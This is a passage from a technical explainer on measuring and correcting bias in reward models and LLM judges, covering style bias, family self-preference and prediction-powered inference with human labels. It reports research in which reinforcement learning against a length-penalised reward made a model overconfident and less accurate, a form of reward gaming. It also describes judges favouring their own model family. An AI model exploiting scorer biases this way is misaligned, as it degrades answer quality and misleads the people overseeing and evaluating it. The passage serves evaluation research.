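With λ = 1, the edit removes the direction completely. For each feature, BiasReducer picks the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

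In the third stage, BiasReducer chooses among these edits for a new dataset, using the responses and their scores but no preference labels. It ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them, and again by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies either the top edit or a combination of up to four. With 100 unlabelled examples from each part of a dataset, its selection matched the one from the full set 89% of the time.

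Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. The baseline in the table is RRM, the better of two methods that trained the reward models further.

| Benchmark | Original (%) | RRM (%) | One edit (%) | Combined edits (%) | Gain from combined edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
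| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

The largest gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human votes in which style and preference conflict. The models had been choosing the wrong response two times out of three because of its style, and the edits raise their accuracy only to the level of guessing. The FsfairX results show that hard pairs alone can't distinguish a fairer scorer from one that now penalises elaborate answers. The second stage's limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against this, and an evaluator can get more by also testing the edited scorer on easy pairs.

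Because the selected edits depend on the dataset, selecting them separately on A's responses and B's could give the two systems different scorers and make their averages unsuitable for comparison. The evaluator should select the edits using the pooled responses of all the systems, then freeze the edited head before calculating any averages.

### How correcting one bias can increase another

A correction can work as intended on one feature and still make a system worse if the corrected reward guides training. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using the score from the Llama-based Skywork model minus a penalty for every token as the reward. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

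| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the system also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

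Reward models score hedged answers lower, and this Skywork model had the second-largest hedging penalty in Fein and colleagues' test, at 27.1 points. When length is also penalized, removing a hedge shortens the answer and increases the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence came from the reviewers' own new tests. Studies of another 12 showed that the optimised system improved but didn't track enough other features. Studies of the remaining 13 never measured the quality of an optimised system.

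Most of these methods rely on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses on which developers test the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction, audit set and definition of true quality, but start from different systems. After optimisation with the corrected reward, the first system improves with no side effects, the second improves but picks up another bias, the third picks up another bias without improving, and the fourth simply gets worse. Any score computed on the audit set is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of every response.

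This is possible because the result depends on which responses optimisation makes common, which in turn depends on the starting system. An audit set of other responses contains no information about the result. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that it is sufficient instead to optimise one system with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare their true quality and all the other unwanted features. In practice nobody has a complete list of those features, so the researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using best-of-N or a short training run on at least two different starting systems.

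### What carries over when the scorer only measures

Correcting a scorer doesn't cause substitution if the scorer is used only to compare finished systems, because nothing is optimising the corrected score. The proof is also less of an obstacle, since the evaluator already has the responses that matter. If the rewrite tests use a random sample of those responses, the tested responses come from the same distribution as the scored ones. However, a correction that worked on someone else's dataset may still fail on this one.

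Correcting for one feature also leaves the effects of others in place, and systems that differ in length often differ in tone. Suppose that in the earlier example A hedges in 30% of its responses and B in only 10%, and that adding a hedge lowers a response's score by 1.0. Hedging lowers A's average score by 0.20 more than B's. Correcting for length alone gives A a lead of 0.30, and correcting for both gives 0.50. B may be shorter and more confident because its developer trained it with a length penalty. In that case, correcting for length alone would leave B with an advantage from its confident tone, which is a side effect of the penalty.

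Whether to correct for hedging depends on whether the hedges were justified. A system that expresses doubt about answers it usually gets right is less useful than one that doesn't. On prompts with right answers, the evaluator can check whether hedges were justified by comparing each system's accuracy when it hedges with its accuracy when it doesn't.

Separate corrections for length, format and tone can't always be summed, because a rewrite that lengthens an answer may also add a list or a hedge. The evaluator can instead rewrite B's responses to match A's typical length, format and tone, and measure the combined effect. Rewriting A's responses in B's style gives a second estimate. If the two estimates differ widely, the effect of style depends on the content, and no single correction is reliable.

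The evaluator should publish the unadjusted gap next to the adjusted one and, for every feature tested, report the slope, its standard error and each system's average. If developers later use the corrected scorer to train or select their systems, the responses are again being optimised against it, so the evaluator has to repeat the tests on the new responses.

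## Testing whether the scorer favours particular model families

A rewrite test can only check a feature that someone can name, but a scorer may also respond to the combination of features that marks a text as the work of one model family, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. This can happen if the scorer and a system started from the same base model, or if the scorer's training pairs included that system's outputs. The scorer and the system may also share a style or a set of values for less obvious reasons.

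Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to work better when the reward model comes from the same lineage as the system being trained, so developers often have a related reward model available. That reward model can still be unreliable for comparing the system with models from other families.

### What reward models inherit

Malik and colleagues ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts to test whether scalar reward models favour the outputs of their own base models. The reward models were based on Llama, Qwen or Tulu, a chat model built on the same base model as Llama's own chat model. If Llama-based reward models rank Llama's responses higher than Qwen-based ones do, the quality of those responses can't explain the difference, because they all scored the same text.

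Each group ranked the responses from its own base model or lineage higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight, though it was statistically significant. It can't be subtracted from an average reward because it is measured in ranks, and the difference in reward between third place and second may be 0.01 points or 2 points. The training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which included Tulu's own outputs, ranked Tulu's responses higher than those trained on Skywork's data did. The base model still had an effect among reward models trained on the same dataset.

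The design can't show which scorers are wrong. The Llama-based ones may score Llama's responses too high, or the Qwen-based ones may score them too low. It also can't detect a preference that all the scorers share.

Fein and colleagues looked at style instead of ancestry. They took 4,800 responses from a dataset with outputs of 24 language models and measured how typical each response was of each of ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each of the ten, they divided the log-probability of the response by its length in bytes, then subtracted the median of the same figure for the other nine. The subtraction keeps plain, predictable text from looking typical of every model. If a response averages −0.50 per byte under one Qwen model and the median for the other nine is −0.60, it scores +0.10 for that Qwen model, which means it is more typical of that model than of the rest.

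They then correlated these scores with the rewards from the five reward models in their length and hedging tests. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative, with individual language models. Squaring these figures suggests that model style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Text typical of a strong model may simply be better, so these correlations don't prove bias. They also pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect which prompts suit which model. The method requires token probabilities, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

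Reward models can also inherit values from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. It computed the reward for every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success". Gemma-based models favoured words such as "love" and "friends", which concern communion, the psychological term for relationships with others. On average, 5 of a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring answers concerned communion and none concerned agency. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words differed in the same way.

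Christian and colleagues tested how far preference data remove the difference by training reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on a second dataset, overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But a Qwen-based reward model still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

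The base models and the reward models lean the same way, so a Llama-based scorer could well favour the kind of advice that a Llama system tends to give when a prompt asks for life advice. However, this evidence comes from one-word answers, and evaluators usually score paragraphs. A higher reward for "freedom" doesn't show that the scorer gives a higher reward to Llama's responses.

### Scoring each family with each family's scorer

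An evaluator can test for a family preference by scoring every system's responses with a scorer from each system's family. Suppose system P and scorer P come from one family, and system Q and scorer Q from another. The evaluator divides each scorer's paired differences by their standard deviation to put them in a common unit. System P then leads system Q by 0.30 under scorer P but trails it by 0.10 under scorer Q.

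Let L be P's lead without any family preference. Let t_P and t_Q be the tilts, meaning how far each scorer shifts the gap towards its own family. Then

L + t_P = 0.30

L − t_Q = −0.10

Subtracting the second line from the first gives t_P + t_Q = 0.40. Statisticians call this sum the interaction between scorer and system. If the tilts are equal, each is 0.20, and L is 0.10, the average of the two measured leads.

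Nothing in the scores shows that the tilts are equal, because two equations can't determine three unknowns. Each row of this table fits the measured leads perfectly:

| Scorer P's tilt | Scorer Q's tilt | P's lead without the tilts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

If scorer P's tilt is more than 0.30, Q is the better system, and averaging the two leads gives the wrong winner. P's true lead can also lie outside the range in the table if one scorer gives its own family scores that are too low. For example, with tilts of −0.10 for scorer P and 0.50 for scorer Q, P's true lead would be 0.40.

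A scorer from a third family can help separate the tilts. If scorer R favours neither system and scores P 0.05 higher, then L is 0.05, scorer P's tilt is 0.25 and scorer Q's is 0.15. The evaluator should check R's training data as well as its base model. GPT-4o made the choices in the Tulu preference data, for example, so a Llama-based reward model trained on them may have picked up GPT-4o's preferences.

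Comparing scorers does not reveal a bias they all share. Suppose P's responses have a polish that every scorer overrates by 0.15. Both measured leads include that 0.15, so it cancels from the interaction but remains in the average. With equal tilts, P's correct lead would then be 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, but the measured leads would still be 0.30 and −0.10.

An interaction can also have causes other than family. If system P had led by 0.30 under scorer P and by 0.10 under scorer Q, scorer Q might just be noisier, which would shrink the gap relative to the standard deviation. Noise is a less likely explanation when the order reverses. But the order can also differ between two scorers because of their training data or by chance, so the evaluator should use several scorers from each family if possible.

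The usual standard error doesn't cover this last risk, because it reflects variation across prompts but not across scorers. In the common unit, each scorer's differences have a standard deviation of 1. If the two scorers' differences have a correlation of 0.5 over 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.03, and the interaction's 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.46.

#### Comparing more than two families

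When there are several families, checking whether each scorer gives its own family higher scores than it gives the others is an unreliable test of favouritism. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show why in *Who Judges Matters*. They used LLM judges from four families to compare the families' responses to 194 prompts, and no judge assessed its own responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each family won, counting each tie as half a win.

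| Family | Wins under its own family's judge | Wins under the other judges | Lift from its own judge (points) | Own judge's lead for it over the other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column mostly measures the quality of each family's responses, and its correlation with the families' overall strength was 0.95. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen's responses did best in the panel as a whole and Yi's did worst. The lift compares different judges on the same responses, as Malik and colleagues did with ranks, and it is the same for Qwen and Yi.

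The average lift is 6.7 points, but part of it comes from the other judges favouring their own families. For example, when another family's judge compares Qwen with other models, a third of those comparisons are against the judge's own family. If every judge shifts each such comparison t points towards its own family, the lift is t + t/3, so t is about 5 points.

### Self-preference in LLM judges

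Researchers have studied family preference more in LLM judges than in reward models. The results for judges don't transfer directly to scalar reward models, but both kinds of scorer start as language models, so some of the causes may be the same.

One likely cause of the preference is familiarity, measured by how probable a response's tokens are under the judge model. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the average token was about twice as probable when the response came from the judge's own family as when it came from another. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. Controlling for human verdicts on the same responses left the effect almost unchanged, which is evidence against the preference being due to better answers from models in the judge's family.

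In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) separated a judge's preference for its own responses from its preference for responses by other models in its family. Nine language models rated 5,364 of their own and each other's responses, and people rated the same responses. For each judge, a regression predicted its ratings from the human ratings, with one extra term for its own responses and another for its family's. In a simplified example, a judge's rating is 0.8 times the human rating, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote the response. A response that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

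GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own responses higher than the human ratings predicted, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B rated its own responses lower than predicted, and the Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The assumption of equal tilts can therefore fail, at least for judges. The effects were often small, but a self-preference of about 0.02 was as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

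A scorer's small bias towards a model family often leaves the ranking unchanged. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. The judges were somewhat less likely to rate a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, but adjusting for this didn't substantially change how the systems compared.

*CoEval* (2026) avoids the problem by dropping any judge from the same company as the system under test. With average scores, however, different panels would then score P and Q, and a stricter panel could make one of them look worse. Dropping both companies' judges for both systems is safer.

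#### Judges that mark themselves down

Some judges don't favour their own responses. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of responses of roughly equal quality, meaning that their average ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own response both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given response both times when neither was its own.

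Eight judges favoured their own responses, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own response in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini to judge which responses are equal in quality. If they overrate Claude's responses, Claude may be right to choose the others.

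#### Preference that is earned

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. In mathematics pairs where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

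However, when Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Strong models faced fewer such cases, but they chose their own wrong answers at a higher rate than weak models did. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem but doesn't guarantee a fair judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models gave their own responses higher win rates than reference judgments did.

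Even the 86% may overstate self-preference. A judge that gets a problem wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and so prefer a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by using a baseline taken from the judge's verdicts on comparisons that don't include its own response. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

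#### A taste that models share

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) found that language models strongly preferred model-written text but showed no clear preference for their own. It reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so the data can be used for the same crossed test as for P and Q.

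All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked model-written text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest. The finding covers only five models, none released after 2024.

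This analysis shows the limits of an interval based on prompts alone. Treating the choices on each item as the evidence made the preference for a model's own text look highly significant, at 3.9 standard errors. But the results varied between pairs of writer and chooser far more than chance would explain, and a test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.14. Żatuchin estimates that adding models to such a study helps more than adding trials. To detect an effect of 5 points, eight models with 200 trials per pair would do about as well as five models with 3,000.

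The experiment used general language models to choose between texts, so it doesn't establish that scalar reward models share the preference for model-written text. If they do, the bias matters most when model-written text is compared with human-written text. An evaluator who sets zero at the average score of human-written references could find that every system scores above zero under every family's scorer, even where people prefer the human text.

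## Checking and correcting the average with human judgments

Human judgments of the systems' own responses can reveal a bias that all the scorers share, which comparing scorers can't detect. A few hundred judgments are often enough to check a comparison of systems and partly correct it.

### Drawing the human-labelled subset

The evaluator picks prompts at random from the comparison and shows people the two systems' saved responses side by side. The sample must be random because the evaluator uses the scorer's mean error on these prompts to estimate its mean error on the rest. Prompts with the largest reward gaps are useful for finding mistakes, but they would distort the estimate of how common mistakes are.

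Raters shouldn't know which system wrote which response, and they should see each system's response first on half of the prompts. If raters choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time, a system always shown first would win 55% of comparisons even though its responses were no better.

The evaluator also has to decide what the labels measure. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer A's response. With one rater per prompt, A gets about 60% of the choices. With a majority vote of three, A wins 64.8% of the prompts (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and with a very large panel it wins nearly all of them. The examples below use the share of individual choices.

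Extra raters for the same prompt are less useful than new prompts when the number of judgments is fixed, as with repeated responses to one prompt. Suppose people choose A 55% of the time overall, and the share who prefer A varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of a single choice is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Differences between prompts account for 0.09 of this, and disagreement between people about the same prompt accounts for the other 0.1575.

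| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 2.7 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 |

Some prompts should still have several raters, because one choice per prompt gives no measure of how much people disagree.

Forcing raters to choose can also distort the labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate real differences of opinion from inattention and from arbitrary picks between two acceptable options. They had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity. When raters compare two responses, they can be allowed to call them equally good, which counts as half a win for each system.

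Every system needs its own labels, because the scorer's error can differ between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than guessing at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

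| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate labels for each system | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates gave a worse result than making no correction. Separate labels gave the right direction for the difference but overstated the lead, so they don't fully make up for such a weak judge.

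There is some evidence that errors often carry over between systems. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) predicts a model's average score or win rate without human labels for that model, and its predictions were close on every benchmark tested. But an evaluator who relies on such a prediction cannot tell when a new system is an exception.

### Agreement by response and by system

The usual check on a scorer is how often it agrees with human choices. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this rate puts only a loose limit on bias. If a scorer agrees with people on a share r of the responses, its estimate of a system's score can still be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, the scorer could put two systems in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 30 percentage points.

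Agreement is more informative when split by which response people chose. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with votes from Chatbot Arena in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 81% of the time when they preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 50% of the time when they preferred Gemini. People chose Claude in 49.6% of these comparisons, but a judge with those agreement rates would give Claude a win rate of 0.496 × 0.81 + 0.504 × 0.50, or about 65%.

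The rates come from only about 41 votes, so they are rough. They also changed with Claude's opponent. When Claude was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 agreed with 82% of the votes for Claude and 64% of the votes for Gemini. With Qwen3-235B as the opponent, the rates were 64% for Claude votes and 50% for Qwen votes.

With many systems, the evaluator can have people compare each one with a common reference, then plot each system's predicted win rate against its human win rate. The scorer overrates or underrates systems that fall far from the diagonal. With 200 labels per system, each human win rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so small departures from the diagonal are weak evidence of bias in the scorer.

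### Turning reward gaps into predicted choices

Human choices and rewards are on different scales. To link them, the evaluator can fit a logistic curve to the labelled prompts:

P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × d)))

Here d is A's reward minus B's. The slope b corrects the scale of the rewards, and the offset a is an advantage or disadvantage for A that is not reflected in the rewards. If the scorer were perfectly calibrated for these two systems, a would be 0 and b would be 1, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Ordinary logistic regression finds the values of a and b that make the observed choices most probable.

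Suppose the fit gives a = −0.3 and b = 0.5:

| A's reward minus B's | Bradley-Terry prediction (%) | Fitted prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 26.9 | 31.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 50.0 |
| 1.0 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| 3.0 | 95.3 | 76.9 |

A has to score 0.6 higher than B before people choose it half the time. That 0.6 is the bias towards A, measured in the scorer's units, whether it comes from length, tone or a family preference. With 200 labels, the standard error of a is at least 0.14, so an offset of −0.3 would barely be distinguishable from zero.

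The binned calibration test can check the shape of the curve, but with 200 labels it detects only large misfits, because each of the five groups of 40 has a standard error of up to 8 points.

Another approach is to train a judge to predict how people's choices split, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) did with a Qwen-based judge. In a test that compared two versions of Gemma on 900 Chatbot Arena prompts, the training brought the predicted win rate closer to the human one.

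### Prediction-powered inference

The mean of the curve's predictions over all the prompts is a predicted win rate. It will be wrong if the curve comes from earlier labels or doesn't fit these systems. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the mean error from new labels and subtracts it.

Let f be the predicted chance that people choose A on a prompt, and let h be 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and ½ for a tie. With N unlabelled prompts and n labelled ones,

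corrected win rate = (mean of f on the N unlabelled prompts) − (mean of f − h on the n labelled prompts)

Suppose the predictions average 62% on 2,000 unlabelled prompts. On another 200 prompts, which people have labelled, the predictions average 63% but people choose A 55% of the time. The scorer overstates A's win rate by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the scorer is. The labelled prompts are a random draw, so the mean of f has the same expected value on both sets of prompts and cancels in expectation, leaving the expected value of h. This holds if the two sets differ only by chance and the predictions don't depend on the labels used to correct them.

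If the evaluator fits the logistic curve to the same 200 labels, the offset makes the mean error on them exactly zero, so there is no error to subtract. The estimate is then the curve's mean on the unlabelled prompts, which has a small bias that shrinks as labels are added. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can fit the curve on half of the labels, estimate its error on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

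The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

SE² = Var(f)/N + Var(f − h)/n

In the example, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors 0.45:

SE² = 0.04/2,000 + 0.2025/200 ≈ 0.00103

The standard error is therefore 3.2 points.

| Estimate | Win rate for A (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 62 | 61.1 to 62.9 |
| 200 human labels alone | 55 | 48.1 to 61.9 |
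| PPI | 54 | 47.7 to 60.3 |

The interval computed from the scorer alone is very narrow because it leaves out the scorer's error. The human labels show that A's lead is uncertain. Adding the scorer's 2,000 predictions narrows the labels-only interval by just 9%, about as much as 40 more labels would. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled prompts, so scoring another 20,000 prompts would barely reduce it.

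### What governs the saving

Plain PPI can be less precise than the labels alone if the predictions are poor. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = (mean of h on labelled) + λ × (mean of f on unlabelled − mean of f on labelled)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses the labels alone. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(f, h) / ( (1 + n/N) × Var(f) )

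In the example the best λ is 0.97, so tuning changes almost nothing. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of only 0.2 with people's choices, plain PPI would have a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the labels alone. The best λ would then be 0.23, which would bring the standard error back to just under 3.5.

The most that the predictions can save depends on their correlation ρ with the labels. Even with unlimited unlabelled prompts, tuned PPI is at best as precise as labels alone would be with 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels:

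| Correlation ρ | Equivalent increase in labels |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.43 (the main example) | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 426% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the human label and the judge's verdict are both binary, no other unbiased estimator does better with the same random samples.

They also prove that the saving in labels is limited for the strongest systems. If a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. High agreement alone isn't enough. When a system answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the true labels 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are correct.

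On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chatbot responses, it came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which is closer to how a reward model works, increased the saving but didn't raise it above two for the strongest model. Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than doing the task. For example, the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system.

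In a preference comparison, agreement can exceed the system's win rate, so this limit may not apply, but the correlation ρ is usually still low. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes in an Arena dataset used by *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). If the two systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement minus 1, or about 0.37. The judge's verdicts would then help at most as much as 16% more human labels.

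Disagreement among people also limits the saving. For the earlier table of raters and prompts, even a scorer that predicted the exact share of people who prefer A on each prompt would have a ρ² with individual choices of 0.09/0.2475, or 0.36. It could add the equivalent of only 57% more labels.

### Comparisons of estimators in 2026

PPI is one of several corrections. The older Rogan–Gladen method, from medical screening, estimates how often the judge is right when people choose A and when they choose B, then uses those two rates to correct the judge's win rate. Maximum likelihood estimates the two rates and the corrected win rate together. Another method, based on the efficient influence function (EIF), estimates the average human label at each judge score, much like the fitted curve, and then corrects the remaining error.

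Chen and colleagues tested these methods on three Arena match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, each with 414 to 494 votes. They gave each method a random 10% of the votes and a judge's verdicts for the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A valid 90% interval should contain the full-data win rate in about 90% of the runs.

| Method | Runs in which the interval contained the win rate | Mean width of the interval (points) |
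|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and match-up | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Plain PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++, EIF and maximum likelihood | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

The last three methods are clearly the best of these. But the ordinary formula, applied to the 41 to 49 revealed votes without any judge, would give an interval only 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing here, which is plausible with so few labels and such weak judges.

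In simulations with 2,000 items and 1% to 10% of them labelled, PPI++ and EIF usually gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain PPI. The two are equivalent for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. For scores with more than two values, EIF with a flexible curve was more precise when the relation between scores and labels was nonlinear. Reward gaps have an S-shaped relation to choices, which favours fitting a curve before applying the correction.

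Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias to reduce variance. Their version of maximum likelihood keeps the judge's error rates within ranges estimated from the labelled data. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and EIF, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that also grouped responses by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. These tests measured error rates and unsafe responses, so the figures may not apply to preferences between two good answers.

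### When the correction fails

Correcting the average with labels from different systems or prompts can produce a narrow confidence interval around a biased estimate. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from last year's systems, on which the scorer overstated the quality of A's predecessor by only 2 points. The corrected estimate for A would be 62 − 2 = 60% instead of 54%, and the interval would not reflect this error. Labels from easier prompts or another language can cause the same problem.

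Labels that aren't a random sample are still usable if the evaluator knows how likely each item was to receive one. An item with a 5% chance then counts twice as much as one with a 10% chance. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such weights in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* for Arena-style platforms, which choose the next pair of models partly based on earlier votes. In synthetic tests, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. But they prove that with an imperfect judge and under realistic conditions, some random sampling has to continue. When the chances are unknown, the evaluator has to model them. Guerdan et al. (2026) develop this approach in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*.

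PPI uses the raters' judgments to correct the scorer, so it doesn't remove any bias that the scorer and raters share. If hurried raters prefer confident wrong answers, as the scorer does, the scorer will mostly agree with them and the correction will barely change the result. Dorner and colleagues note that poorly instructed crowdworkers can also be biased judges who need correction. For factual or technical prompts, the evaluator can have experts label a random part of the subset and check whether the ordinary raters favour one system more than the experts do.

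If an LLM judge replaces the raters, PPI estimates the judge's win rate for A instead of the human one, and the interval doesn't account for differences between the judge's choices and people's. A judge's labels are also much more consistent than people's, so ρ tends to be higher and the interval narrower, which makes the result look more reliable than one based on people. If the budget allows, it is simpler to run the judge on every prompt and report it as a second scorer.

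### When human labels alone are the better buy

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a rule for dividing a budget between people and a scorer. Let c be the cost of scoring one item divided by the cost of a human label, and let M be the mean of (f − h)². With plain PPI, the evaluator should buy only human labels if

M ≥ Var(h) / (1 + c)

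Otherwise, the best share of prompts to label is

√( c × M / (Var(h) − M) )

In the main example, M is 0.45² + 0.08², or 0.209, and Var(h) is 0.2475. Human labels alone are better if c is more than about 0.18. A small reward model costs far less than that, but an expensive reasoning judge or generating thousands of extra responses could cost more. If c is 0.001, the best plan is to label about 7% of the prompts, which gives a variance 13% lower than spending the whole budget on labels.

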